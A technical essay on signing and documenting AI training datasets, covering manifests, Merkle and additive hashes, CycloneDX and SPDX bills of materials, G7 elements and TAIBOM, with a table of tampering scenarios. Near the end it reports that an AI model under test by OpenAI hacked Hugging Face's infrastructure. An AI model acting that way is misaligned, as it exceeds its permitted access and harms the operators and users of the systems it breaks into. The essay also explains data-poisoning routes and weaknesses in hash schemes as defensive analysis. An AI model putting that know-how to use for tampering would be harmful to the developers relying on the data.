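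Datasets are a minor part of this. Maruseac and colleagues list them among the files that one signature can cover, along with weights, configuration files and tokenizers. A developer who distributes a small fine-tuning set in the same folder as a model can therefore sign both together. The signature shows that she released the files together, but not that she trained the model on that data.

The lab could also point the software at a folder that contains only its two shards, because the hashing doesn't require the files to be weights. The signature would be valid, but *model-signing 1.1.1* uses the same predicate type for everything it signs, so the statement would be marked as a model signature. The statement would also have no standard place for the dataset's version or license. Maruseac and colleagues list an annotations section for such details as future work, and they were still discussing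 with the Coalition for Secure AI how to add information about training data.

Proper dataset signatures were also still only planned in 2025. Google named them as a future goal when the software came out in April, as did Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, and OpenSSF called them the next extension. In September, the Coalition for Secure AI wrote that the same approach could apply to datasets "once the software components are in place". A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, showed how the project could expand to cover models, datasets and associated files in a single manifest.

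In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean proposes separate attestations for model signatures, SLSA provenance and bills of materials. This would be useful for datasets because the publisher could sign a dataset's contents once, and each developer who trained on it could issue their own attestation that refers to the same digest.

### Credentials adapted from photographs and video

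The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) specifies signed records called Content Credentials, which document where a media file, such as a photograph or video, came from and reveal later changes to it. The coalition's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use them for training data.

If the dataset is a single file, one credential contains its hash. The publisher normally stores this credential in a separate "sidecar" file, because a text file, unlike a photograph, has no place to embed one. For a dataset with many files, a top-level credential can list each file as an ingredient. Photographs listed as ingredients may have credentials from their own publishers, which let a recipient trace some of the data further back than the dataset's maker. A publisher can also use a "collection data hash", a plain list of addresses and digests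 much like the lab's manifest.

C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the parts of a dataset used for training, testing and evaluation, so that others can check whether the developer picked the test examples selectively. It warns that an attacker could poison a model by changing this division, or the order of the training data, without altering any example. A sorted manifest can't reveal a change of order, because sorting discards the original order.

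The developer of a model can sign a separate Content Credential for it, which lists the training data as an ingredient.

C2PA's worked example has only one video file in each of the three parts. The guidance mentions that a language model's training set might contain trillions of items. A plain list of one trillion items would need 32 terabytes for the digests alone.

Much of this approach appeared in VAMP, a system that Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane proposed in 2021 in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They adapted VAMP from an earlier system for authenticating news media and offered it as a set of requirements for extending C2PA. C2PA's guidance cites the paper.

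In VAMP, the publisher of `training.csv` puts a signed file called `training.csv.man` next to it. This file contains digests of the data and the labels, along with descriptive fields, in canonical JSON or its binary equivalent, CBOR. When someone converts or combines datasets, the new record points to the records of the originals. A public ledger preserves the order in which publishers submitted their records, so a recipient doesn't have to trust each publisher's clock.

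VAMP also lets the publisher compute one digest for the whole file, one for each fixed-length chunk, or one for each minibatch, the small group of examples that a training program processes at a time. Stokes and colleagues built the system as a web service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, but their paper reports no measurements on datasets.

### How much should one digest cover?

How much data to put under one digest is the main design choice in signing a dataset, and the one that Google's white paper left open. For a billion records and 32-byte SHA-256 digests, the options look like this:

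| The signed record contains | Approximate size | What a recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's name or web address | Under 100 bytes | Nothing about the contents |
| One digest of the whole dataset | 32 bytes | That nothing has changed, after reading all of it |
| One digest per file, with 10,000 files | 320 KB, plus file names | That a particular file hasn't changed |
| One digest per record | 32 GB | That a particular record is present and hasn't changed |

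OMS uses one digest per file, so if a check fails, the recipient can download the damaged file again and keep the rest. A single digest for the whole dataset would show only that something had changed somewhere in perhaps fifty terabytes. Per-file digests are enough for most storage and distribution problems.

Digests for individual records help answer other questions. After a researcher finds a poisoned document, for example, a developer may want to check her copy of a dataset for it without downloading 32 GB of digests.

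A Merkle tree combines the digests of a dataset's records into one. The publisher hashes each record, then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many digests. She repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. A billion records take 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The publisher signs only the root, which is 32 bytes long.

To prove that a record is in the dataset, the publisher sends the record together with the digest it was paired with in each round. The recipient hashes the record, combines the result with the first of these digests, hashes again, and continues upward. If she ends at the signed root, the record was in the tree. The proof contains about 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. (Sigstore's log uses the same kind of proof to show that it contains an entry.)

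The publisher still has to keep the 32 GB of record digests or be able to compute them again, and also storing the upper levels of the tree roughly doubles the space. Everyone has to build the tree by the same rules, including the rule for an odd digest left over at the end of a round. The proofs suit occasional checks better than routine reading, because sending one with every record would add 960 GB to the dataset, and for short texts the proof would often be longer than the record.

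Proving that a record is absent is harder. Suppose a novelist wants evidence that a certain short story isn't in the dataset. If the publisher built the tree in file order, the story could be at any of a billion positions, and only the complete list of digests would rule it out. But if the publisher sorted the digests first, it can show the two adjacent digests that the story's digest would fall between, with a proof for each, which takes about 1,920 bytes in total.

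The novelist has to be sure that the publisher sorted the list. A dishonest publisher could put the story's digest out of order and then show that nothing lies between the two digests that should surround it. A keyed tree prevents this because the digest determines the record's position. Each bit of the digest specifies a left or right turn on the way down from the root, so the story has only one valid place, and the publisher proves that this place is empty. The tree has 256 levels, but the proofs can stay short because almost all its branches are empty and anyone can compute their values.

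Both methods work only for exact copies. If the dataset contains the story with one extra space, the novelist's version has a different digest, and the publisher can truthfully prove that the novelist's version is absent. Using a canonical form that removes unimportant differences would help with spacing, but not with a changed sentence.

### Checking data as a model trains on it

A lab may verify a dataset on arrival but not start training until weeks later, and someone could alter the stored copy in the meantime. The safest time to check a record is when the training program loads it. But training programs shuffle their data, often mixing several datasets in the same batch, so records no longer arrive in the order the publisher hashed them.

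Stokes and colleagues faced a version of this problem in VAMP. A digest for each minibatch lets the program check data as it goes, but the publisher must either guess the minibatch size or compute a set of digests for every likely size. Their scheme also keeps minibatches intact and shuffles only their order.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, take a different approach, using a hash that gives the same result in any order. Their system checks models and datasets on the graphics processor (GPU) that does the training. For datasets it uses a lattice hash. The publisher hashes each record separately, splits each digest into 16-bit numbers and adds the digests up position by position, discarding any overflow. For records M₁ to Mₖ and an ordinary hash function h, the digest of the dataset is

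D = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ), with each position taken modulo 2¹⁶.

A toy version with two positions, each modulo 100, shows how it works. Suppose records A, B and C have the digests (37, 82), (55, 40) and (21, 93):

| Step | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher adds A, B and C | 113, keep 13 | 215, keep 15 |
| Training program's first batch: C and A | 58 | 175, keep 75 |
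| Second batch: B, added to the running total | 113, keep 13 | 115, keep 15 |

The publisher signs the total, (13, 15). The training program reads the records in a different order but computes the same total. If an attacker replaces record B with one whose digest is (60, 12), the total becomes (18, 87) and the check fails.

An honest publisher can use the same arithmetic to update the dataset's digest when a record changes, by subtracting the old record's digest and adding the new one. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) gives this as the reason for adopting the method. The company was sending frequent updates to copies of a configuration database and wanted to avoid hashing the whole database after each one. A Merkle tree also allows quick updates, but only for someone who keeps the whole tree in memory.

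In Sentry, each record carries a label, its digest and a number that identifies its source. The program keeps a separate running total for each source, so it can mix datasets and still compare each total with the digest that the source's publisher signed. The signed statement follows Sigstore's format.

Gan and Ghodsi tested dataset checking on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and HellaSwag, a set of short texts for testing common sense. Authentication, which consists of computing and checking the hashes, was up to 180 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. The whole process of loading, checking and preparing the data was up to 27 times as fast for CIFAR-10 and 10 times for HellaSwag, partly because the preparation also moved to the GPU. With batches of 32 records, authentication took 13% of the total time for CIFAR-10 and 5% for HellaSwag on the GPU, compared with 41% and 76% on the CPU.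 Increasing the number of sources from one to 128 added only about 15% to authentication time.

Both datasets are tiny by current standards. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures of 3,072 bytes each, or about 154 MB. Fifty terabytes of text would be more than 300,000 times as large. The experiments show that a GPU can do this arithmetic quickly, but they don't show how Sentry would perform when thousands of GPUs read from shared storage.

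The check also comes late. The program can compare its running total with the signed digest only after adding every record, so the model has already trained on all the data before anyone learns that some of it was wrong. This matters little for CIFAR-10, because developers usually train on it for many passes and could stop after the first. Large language models often train on much of their data only once, so the result would arrive near the end of an expensive run. The result would also identify only which source failed, not which record. The lab could check the data in a separate pass before training, but it would have to read everything twice. Comparing each record with the digest stored next to it would be faster, but it protects the data only if a signature also covers those digests.

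Canonical form is a problem here too. Sentry computes a picture's digest from its raw pixel values, before the publisher encodes the picture for storage. A recipient can reproduce that digest only if decoding restores exactly the same pixels, and decoding a JPEG doesn't. For HellaSwag, Gan and Ghodsi pad the texts in a batch to equal length and set the size of the hashed block to match. Shuffling the dataset therefore leaves the total unchanged only if that length never varies or the hash leaves out the padding. By their description, the digest also omits the label, so an attacker could swap the labels of two pictures without changing the total. VAMP's digests do include labels.

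A more serious weakness is that Sentry's digest is short. It has 64 bytes, or 32 numbers of 16 bits, while Facebook's version has 2 KB, 32 times as much. Sentry follows the implementation in Folly, a code library from Facebook's parent company (Meta, 2025), but that implementation does not compile with fewer than 1,000 numbers. Meta recommends 1,024 numbers of 16 bits and rates this setting at over 200 bits of security, meaning an attack would take more than 2²⁰⁰ steps.

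Sixty-four bytes would be plenty for an ordinary hash function, but an additive hash needs more because an attacker can search an enormous number of groups of altered records for one whose digests add up to the right total. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha, 2016) reports that earlier hashes of this kind need several thousand bits to match the collision resistance of an ordinary 256-bit hash. With an additive hash, matching a digest that the publisher has already signed is no harder than finding two datasets with the same digest, although it would be harder with a good ordinary hash.

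A simpler additive hash with an n-bit output has an estimated security of roughly 2√n bits, assuming that the best attack known at the time of the estimate can't be improved. For Meta's 16,384-bit hash, the formula gives 256 bits, consistent with Meta's rating. For Sentry's 512-bit (64-byte) hash, it gives about 45 bits, so an attack would take some 35 trillion steps, which is within reach of ordinary hardware. This estimate is rough because Sentry's hash has a different structure and the attack involves changing many records at once. Even so, the 64-byte version can't be relied on to stop a determined attacker, and the published speeds don't show how fast Sentry would be with the recommended length.

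Repeated records are a problem at either length. If an attacker adds 65,536 copies of the same poisoned record, every 16-bit position returns to its earlier value and the total doesn't change. Publishers can prevent this by attaching a unique number to each record before hashing it. Gan and Ghodsi do this for the blocks of a model, but their description of dataset hashing doesn't mention it. If the dataset is shuffled, each record would have to keep its number.

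Maitin-Shepard and colleagues compute a short digest by adding points on an elliptic curve instead of lists of small numbers. The items can still be added in any order, and a digest of about 32 bytes gives the usual 128-bit security. Their software handled over 3 million items per second on a 2013-era desktop processor. At that rate, a billion short records would take under six minutes.

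## What does a bill of materials say about a dataset?

A signed digest lets a recipient confirm that she has the publisher's exact files, but it doesn't show where the text came from, which license covers it or whether it contains people's email addresses. A bill of materials can record all of this, though most of its contents are the bill's author's own description. Neither of the two main formats requires a digest for a dataset, so a valid bill may not identify a particular set of files.

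### One dataset in two formats

Suppose the lab publishes its two cleaned shards as "English Web Text", and a developer trains a model on them and wants both in the bill for her product. CycloneDX, which calls its AI version an ML-BOM, treats a dataset as a component like any other and lists it beside the product's libraries and models. With identifiers and digests shortened, the entry could look like this:

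```json
{
  "type": "data",
  "bom-ref": "english-web-text",
  "name": "English Web Text",
  "version": "2026-09-03",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "91be..." } ],
  "data": [ {
    "type": "dataset",
    "contents": { "url": "lab-store/english-web-text" },
    "classification": "public",
    "sensitiveData": [ "names", "email addresses" ],
    "description": "Filtered English web text for pretraining",
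    "governance": {
      "owners": [ { "organization": { "name": "Example Lab" } } ]
    }
  } ]
}
```

The model has its own entry in the same bill. CycloneDX builds a model card into that entry, with fields for the model's task, architecture, test results and limitations. The card's `datasets` field points to the dataset by its `bom-ref`:

```json
"modelCard": {
  "modelParameters": {
    "task": "text-generation",
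    "datasets": [ { "ref": "english-web-text" } ]
  }
}
```

Little of this information is required. The bill must identify its format and version, each component must have a type and a name, and each item under `data` must have a type. AppThreat's *cdx 16.ComponentData*, a programmer's reference for version 1.6, marks the contents, classification, description and governance fields as optional. The digest, recorded under `hashes`, is also optional.

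CycloneDX's own worked example for version 1.7, which describes an invented text-to-speech model, has no digest for the model's training data. The entry for that data lists a publisher, a link, the classification "public" and the version "SNAPSHOT", which Java developers use for a version that may still change. A reader could identify the dataset from this entry but couldn't tell which state of it the model used.

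SPDX divides its fields into profiles, of which only the Core profile is mandatory. The Dataset profile came in with version 3.0 in April 2024. Here is the same dataset in that format:

```json
{
  "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
  "spdxId": "lab/english-web-text",
  "creationInfo": "_:creation-1",
  "name": "English Web Text",
  "software_packageVersion": "2026-09-03",
  "originatedBy": [ "lab/organization" ],
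  "builtTime": "2026-09-03T19:40:00Z",
  "releaseTime": "2026-09-10T09:00:00Z",
  "software_downloadLocation": "lab-store/english-web-text",
  "software_primaryPurpose": "data",
  "dataset_datasetType": [ "text" ],
  "dataset_datasetSize": 2400000000,
  "dataset_dataCollectionProcess": "Crawl of public pages, August 2026",
  "dataset_dataPreprocessing": [
    "Dropped documents under 50 words",
    "Dropped non-English documents",
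    "Removed near-duplicates"
  ],
  "dataset_knownBias": [ "Mostly US news sites" ],
  "dataset_hasSensitivePersonalInformation": "yes",
  "verifiedUsing": [
    { "type": "Hash", "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "91be..." }
  ]
}
```

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026), an account of how the SPDX working group designed the Dataset profile, lists six required fields: the originator, build time, release time, download location, primary purpose and type of data. SPDX's *Dataset* also requires each dataset to have exactly one declared license, which its publisher states, and exactly one concluded license, which the bill's author believes applies. The licenses are in separate relationship records outside the excerpt, as is the link to the model, a relationship of type `trainedOn`. The digest goes in the optional `verifiedUsing` field.

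A reader learns from the CycloneDX entry who is responsible for the data and how sensitive the lab considers it. The SPDX entry gives her a better idea of how the lab made the dataset and what might be wrong with it. The lab could put its collection and cleaning steps in CycloneDX's `description` field, but a program searching a thousand bills wouldn't look for them there. SPDX has a separate field for each topic, although the text is mostly free-form. A program could find every dataset with an entry under `knownBias`, but it couldn't reliably determine whether two of them have the same bias.

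Outside the dataset entry, CycloneDX also lets an author list the ancestors a component was derived from. The `formulation` section can record the workflows and steps that produced the component, and a supplier can keep that section in a separate document with tighter access. The author can also declare a list of components complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness.

In both formats, a single hash value doesn't show how the lab combined several files into one digest. In this example, the value is the root hash of the lab's manifest, so a recipient also needs the manifest and the rule for hashing it. The alternative is to list every shard as its own entry, which could mean ten thousand entries for a real collection.

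### Which entries can anyone check?

The table below covers the fields in both excerpts and the rest of SPDX's Dataset profile. "By machine" means a program can check the entry using the bill and public records. "With the data" means checking the entry requires the dataset's files. For all other entries, the reader has to rely on the author's word.

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX | How to check it |
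|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier within the bill | `bom-ref` | `spdxId` (required) | By machine |
| Name and version | `name` (required), `version` | `name`, `packageVersion` | By machine, if a public hub lists the dataset |
| Location and means of access | `contents` | `downloadLocation` (required), `datasetAvailability` | By machine, if the address is public |
| Declared license | `licenses` | `hasDeclaredLicense` (required) | By machine, if the publisher tags its license |
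| Digest | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` | With the data |
| Size | No separate field | `datasetSize` | With the data |
| Kind of data | `type` (required) | `primaryPurpose`, `datasetType` (both required) | With the data |
| Cleaning steps | No separate field | `dataPreprocessing` | With the data, in part |
| Personal information | `sensitiveData` | `hasSensitivePersonalInformation`, `anonymizationMethodUsed` | With the data, in part |
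| Noise and bias | No separate field | `datasetNoise`, `knownBias` | With the data, in part |
| Maker or owner | `governance` | `originatedBy` (required) | Author's word |
| Build and release times | No separate field | `builtTime`, `releaseTime` (both required) | Author's word |
| Method of collection | No separate field | `dataCollectionProcess`, `sensor` | Author's word |
| Concluded license | `licenses` | `hasConcludedLicense` (required) | Author's word |
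| Confidentiality | `classification` | `confidentialityLevel` | Author's word |
| Intended use and updates | No separate field | `intendedUse`, `datasetUpdateMechanism` | Author's word |
| General description | `description` | `description` | Author's word |
| Author and date of the bill | `metadata` | `creationInfo` (required) | Author's word, unless the bill has a signature |

The entries that a program can check without the data are mostly labels and addresses, which help a reader find a dataset but include little information about its contents.

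Someone with access to the data can check some fields fully and others only partly. A program can confirm the digest and size. It can also confirm that no document in English Web Text has fewer than 50 words, but not that the lab dropped documents for that reason alone. A scan that finds email addresses proves that the dataset contains personal information, but finding none doesn't prove that the dataset is free of it. If a company keeps its training data private, its customers have to trust the company on all of these entries.

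Bill of materials formats aren't designed to verify the descriptions they contain. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), the official standard for version 1.7, states that it defines no mechanism for verifying that a bill is accurate or complete. A signature on the bill shows who vouches for the description, but it isn't a signature on the dataset or the model. If the bill contains the dataset's digest, however, an author who signs it commits to a claim about those exact bytes.

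A digest also makes a bill much more useful after an incident. Suppose the lab finds a poisoned document in its September 3 release. A company that recorded digests can search its bills for `91be...` and list the models recorded as using that release. A company that recorded only the name will find every model trained on any release of English Web Text and have to work out which ones used the September 3 release, though that is still much better than having no inventory. Neither search will find a model trained on someone else's mixture that includes English Web Text, unless the bill lists the mixture's ancestors.

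### How the SPDX fields came about

The SPDX working group on AI deliberately kept the required set small. The group formed in 2021 and by May 2024 had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, 20 of whom attended more than six. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that members considered 103 candidate fields, drawing on earlier documentation schemes such as model cards and datasheets. They kept a field only if it was relevant, SPDX could represent it, and members agreed it was necessary. That left 36 fields, with 20 in the AI profile, 18 in the Dataset profile, and some in both.

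Practitioners had objected to more detailed drafts because their organizations didn't keep such records. Much of the information may not be accessible anywhere. Even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image datasets, don't fully disclose their sources.

Two of the group's compromises affect what a reader learns. After feedback at a 2022 conference in Japan, members gave up on tracking AI lineage and data lineage separately and recorded both in the field for the collection process. The parent of a cleaned dataset may therefore be named only in free text. The group also decided against listing every possible kind of bias and created one field, `knownBias`, for biases that someone has already documented, so an empty field may mean only that nobody checked for bias.

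Rajbahadur and colleagues found that SPDX had fields for 13 of the 14 types of information they took from the EU AI Act's registration rules, and for all 46 requirements they extracted from eight studies. They also interviewed ten practitioners without showing them the proposed fields. SPDX covered everything the practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment details, which the group had put off to a later version.

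These results show that SPDX has fields for most of the information people want, but not that anyone can supply it. In a trial at a large multinational software company, external APIs and web scraping could fill 40% of the fields for third-party models, and the rest would have to come from the supplier or from manual work. The fields may be no easier to fill for datasets, since over 70% of the datasets on Hugging Face, a hub for models and datasets, lack complete documentation, according to studies that Rajbahadur and colleagues cite.

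### The G7's minimum elements

If most fields are optional, buyers and suppliers need some other agreement about which ones to fill in. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cybersecurity agencies, published a list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials, meant to supplement the ordinary ones for software. The list contains 50 elements (48 by its best-known critics' count) in seven clusters, which cover the bill itself, the system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance.

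Ten elements describe datasets: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship and license. Including a hash improves on the formats' own required fields. But the agencies ask for a version, a timestamp and a hash algorithm as separate elements for each model, and not for each dataset. They also describe the dataset hash as computed "over the dataset file", which doesn't fit a dataset made up of many files.

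The provenance element covers the dataset's sources, how it was collected, all cleaning and labeling steps, who created it, and how any synthetic data was made. This is so broad that one supplier could write "web crawl" and another could write forty pages, and both could reasonably say they had followed the guidance. The dependency element is confusing because it is supposed to list the software used to create and maintain the dataset and also to reflect any larger dataset it was derived from.

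In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that this list can't serve as a baseline. Friedman previously led the US government's work on software bills of materials. They compare the G7 document with the minimum elements for software that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in 2021. The NTIA elements were meant as a baseline for everyone, whereas the G7 agencies write that theirs "are not mandatory".

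I don't think that objection carries much weight by itself.

A voluntary list can work as a baseline if everyone reads it the same way, and Friedman and Leiserson advise against fixing particular fields in law. Their stronger criticism is that many of the elements are defined too loosely for two suppliers to fill them in consistently. The provenance element for datasets is a good example. They also complain that the agencies, unlike NTIA with its list for software, didn't develop theirs through an open process with industry and researchers.

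Friedman and Leiserson propose a smaller set as a starting point for such a process. For datasets, it begins with nine fields:

- name
- version or date
- location
- an integrity reference, such as a digest
- sensitivity
- license
- supplier, meaning whoever the developer got the data from
- creator
- supporting documentation

They list four more that matter for security but are harder to standardize: the data's original sources, the datasets it derives from, its country of origin and its processing history. For example, the developer knows which hub she downloaded English Web Text from and which lab made it, but its sources are a huge number of web pages, it has no single country of origin, and only the lab knows exactly how it processed the text.

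This set includes the version and date that the G7 list lacks. It is less strict about integrity, because the memo accepts a "checksum" or an equivalent mechanism for very large datasets. Simple checksums catch accidental damage, but an attacker can easily construct a different file with the same checksum, so only a cryptographic digest would help against tampering.

Friedman and Leiserson expect information about sources to be frequently missing for the most widely used models, because the largest commercial developers often treat their training data as a trade secret. The memo recommends keeping the fields anyway and recording each gap as a known unknown. A customer could then at least tell whether a supplier doesn't know where its data came from or won't disclose it.

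### Passing integrity statements down a chain

A bill can contain one digest for a dataset and another for the model trained on it, but CycloneDX and SPDX leave both to the author. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a Trusted AI Bill of Materials in which signed digests are part of the basic design. For the model trained on English Web Text, the chain would run as follows:

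1. The lab creates a signed `TrainingData` object containing the dataset's digest, location, access time and license.
2. The developer groups it with any other datasets she uses in a `DataPack`.
3. A `TrainedSystem` object links the `DataPack` to the signed training code.
4. Training produces a `Weights` object with its own signed digest, and a `Config` object connects the weights to the training data.
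5. An `InferenceSystem` object combines that configuration with the code that runs the finished model.

A customer can start from the running system and follow the links back to the dataset, checking a signature and digest at each step. The dataset and the weights are signed separately, and other signed objects connect them. If someone later discovers that English Web Text is poisoned, they can follow the same links forward to every model that lists it.

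A signed bill still doesn't prove that the listed data produced the weights. A dishonest developer could list a clean `DataPack`, train on something else and sign the result, and every check would pass. AIBoMGen, a research system, tries to address this by having the training platform write and sign the bill. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes dataset providers and signers are trustworthy, and that it has no procedure yet for revoking statements about a dataset later found to be compromised.

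One proposal for datasets of many petabytes is to sign digests for only a sample of the blocks. This would detect widespread corruption but not a careful attack. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks and an attacker alters one block at random, there is a 99% chance that the sample will miss the change.

The paper compares TAIBOM with existing formats through four use cases and reports no measurements. The comparison is unfair to those formats in places. Safronov and colleagues write that SPDX represents datasets as generic files or packages, although its Dataset profile had been out for about a year. They also write that CycloneDX can't systematically bind a dataset to a specific model, although the `datasets` field in its model card is meant for this. They are right that this field contains only a label within the bill. But if the bill also contains digests for the dataset and the model,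 and its author signs it, she makes much the same claim as she would with TAIBOM. The main difference is that TAIBOM doesn't leave adding the digests and signing up to her.

### Is a bill of materials necessary at all?

In 2024 Google's white paper on AI supply chains listed the choice between ML-BOMs and provenance as an open question for the industry. Chaudhuri and colleagues said in a footnote that they thought SLSA provenance could capture the supply-chain information in an ML-BOM, and that a model card typically contained the rest. They added that this view might change.

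The lab's cleaning job shows the appeal of this position. Its SLSA provenance, which the platform wrote while the job ran, identifies the configuration file that sets the 50-word limit. Somebody also typed "Dropped documents under 50 words" into a text field in the SPDX entry. If an engineer later lowers the limit to 40 and nobody updates the bill, the provenance will point to the right configuration and the bill will be wrong. Maintaining two accounts of the same job takes more work, and they can become inconsistent.

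SLSA has no standard fields for a dataset's license, personal information or known biases. Google's approach leaves these to the model card, so if ten models use English Web Text, ten model cards have to repeat the facts about it, usually in prose. A company that wants to find every product trained on data with a noncommercial license needs a structured field that a program can search. Documentation attached to the dataset would avoid the repetition, but it would also need agreed fields, which would make it close to a bill of materials.

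A developer can also write a bill of materials when provenance doesn't exist. An entry for a ten-year-old dataset from a public hub can record its digest, where she got it and what she doesn't know, even though nobody can now generate trustworthy SLSA provenance for the job that created it. Friedman and Leiserson add that a buyer can easily check whether a bill exists and is well formed, and that the supplier may be in breach of contract if the product's contents turn out to differ from the bill.

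So Google has the better case on integrity, because a description written afterwards adds little to a record that a well-secured platform signed during the job. The case for a bill is stronger for licensing, privacy and keeping an inventory. A lab can also use both, with the bill referring to the lab's SLSA provenance for the processing history instead of repeating it.

Google doesn't seem to have published a newer position. Mihai Maruseac, one of the white paper's authors, took part in a 2025 conference panel on harmonizing SLSA and SPDX. Rajbahadur and colleagues say the panel was meant to gather ideas for reducing duplicate metadata. This suggests some interest in using both, though taking part in a panel doesn't establish company policy. The SPDX group plans to make its AI bills of materials work with SLSA's provenance and Croissant's dataset descriptions.

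## What do these records prove about a dataset's integrity?

Suppose the lab releases English Web Text with a signed manifest, SLSA provenance and a bill of materials. If all of a recipient's checks succeed, she knows that certain parties made certain claims about these exact files. Whether she should train on the files depends on how those parties could know their claims were true, and on who would notice if they were wrong.

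### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts signed claims into three kinds. It wrote with models in mind, but the same kinds work for English Web Text:

- **Integrity:** this release has the digest `91be...`, as attested by the lab's release account.
- **Provenance:** this release came from version 3.2 of the filtering job, run on a particular manifest of raw shards, as attested by the lab's data platform.
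- **Property:** no document in this release has fewer than 50 words, as attested by the employee who wrote the bill of materials.

An identifiable party signs each claim. The recipient decides whether she trusts that party, then checks the signature before relying on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, she can stop trusting whoever made it.

A user can check most of a lab's integrity claim by hashing the files. If the lab publishes the wrong digest by mistake, little harm is done, because the digest won't match the files and the user can ask the lab for the right one. The user still has to trust that the lab controls the account behind the claim. The *Claimant model* from Sigsum, a project that logs signed checksums, describes a publisher who claims that some data has a certain hash and that nobody else produced it. Only the publisher can verify this claim, and the penalty for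 a false one is a damaged reputation.

A dishonest publisher could also sign two different collections as the September 3 release and send them to different customers. Both checks would succeed, and the customers would discover the difference only by comparing digests. The Go programming language uses a public log to guard against this problem. According to transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, anyone can check that each version of a Go module appears in the log at most once. A similar log for datasets would expose the two September 3 releases.

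Provenance is harder to check, because a cleaned shard looks much the same whether or not the job that produced it read an extra file. The recipient has to trust the platform's administrators, its isolation between jobs and its tracking of inputs. *Aegon* (2026), which proposes a protocol for logging AI systems' access to content, acknowledges that such a log can reveal tampering with recorded events but can't guarantee completeness if the platform is hostile. If the platform accidentally leaves out an input, its signature on the incomplete list is still valid. If its operators lie, someone with the code and the raw shards may be able to expose them by rerunning the job, but nobody else can. Because one platform signs for many datasets, a recipient who stops trusting it has to reconsider all of them.

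Property claims vary the most. As with the entries in a bill of materials, a recipient can check some of them against the files and has to take others on trust. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, has a useful rule for deciding how much to believe. For a piece of evidence e,

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e)).

Here properties(e) is the set of properties the evidence is supposed to establish, and Cap(source(e)) is the set its source can establish. Someone other than the source must decide what belongs in the second set. The recipient should trust only the properties in both sets. Suppose a program finds no email addresses in English Web Text and issues a signed report that the dataset is free of personal information. The program can establish only that no text matched its pattern. Koch's system would reject the whole report, including the justified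 part, because it goes beyond what the program can establish.

Someone must also be able to find false claims. The Coalition for Secure AI's approach builds on the *Claimant Model* from the documentation for Trillian, a program that runs transparency logs. The model has a claimant, a believer who acts on the claim, a verifier who can check it, and an arbiter who deals with claimants caught making false claims. Claims must be signed and falsifiable. The believer can wait for verification, or act first and rely on a verifier to find false claims later. Waiting makes more sense when a mistake would be expensive, as with a long training run.

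A single release can need several verifiers. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* gives the example of a phone maker whose update has a certain hash, has a unique version number and is free of known attack vectors. The maker's own security team checks the hash and version number, but an outside security company has to analyze the update for attack vectors. A dataset publisher can easily find people to check hashes and version numbers, but it is much less clear who could do a similar security analysis of a large body of text.

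### Six events

Suppose an employee signs the manifest and the bill of materials with her work login. The data platform meets SLSA's Build Level 3 and signs the provenance with its own key. The recipient expects that employee's identity, that platform, the lab's official code repository, the usual configuration file and an input manifest that the lab has approved. The recipient accepts any release tag from the official repository and checks that the files match the digests in all three records.

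Here is what her checks show if something goes wrong:

| Event | Signed manifest | Provenance | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub swaps a file | Fails | Fails | Fails, if it includes a digest |
| An insider edits a shard after processing, before the release is signed | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| An insider changes the filter code in the official repository | Passes | Passes | Passes |
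| A thief signs a doctored release with the employee's account | Passes | Missing, or fails | Passes |
| The publisher is malicious | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A poisoned document was on the web before the crawl | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The hub is the simplest case because it can replace `clean-01.jsonl` but can't produce the employee's signature on a manifest with the new digest. In July 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked the hub Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attack reached the company's production infrastructure. The attack didn't necessarily alter any datasets, but anyone with a signed manifest from a dataset's publisher could have checked their own copy without waiting for the hub's investigation.

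A hostile hub can also send the August release with August's genuine records, so the recipient has to check that she received the version she asked for. Or the hub can leave the shards alone and change something the signature doesn't cover, such as a script that loads them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes this weakness in AI releases where only some files, such as the model weights, are signed. The attack it describes exploits the unsigned templates around a model, and signing and verifying the entire release prevents it. A dataset publisher should likewise include loading scripts and other supporting files in the manifest.

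In the second event, the filtering job finishes on Thursday, an insider adds documents to a shard on Friday, and the employee unknowingly signs the altered release the following week. Her signature is genuine, and the bill contains the digest of the altered files because someone computed it after the edit. Only the provenance still has Thursday's digest. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends one attestation after a model is trained and another at publication, since an insider could tamper with the model in between.

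The insider could try to get matching provenance by running a platform job that only copies the altered shard from input to output. SLSA accounts for this and doesn't treat it as a problem. The new provenance would have the right output digest but the wrong repository or build steps, so the recipient would reject it.

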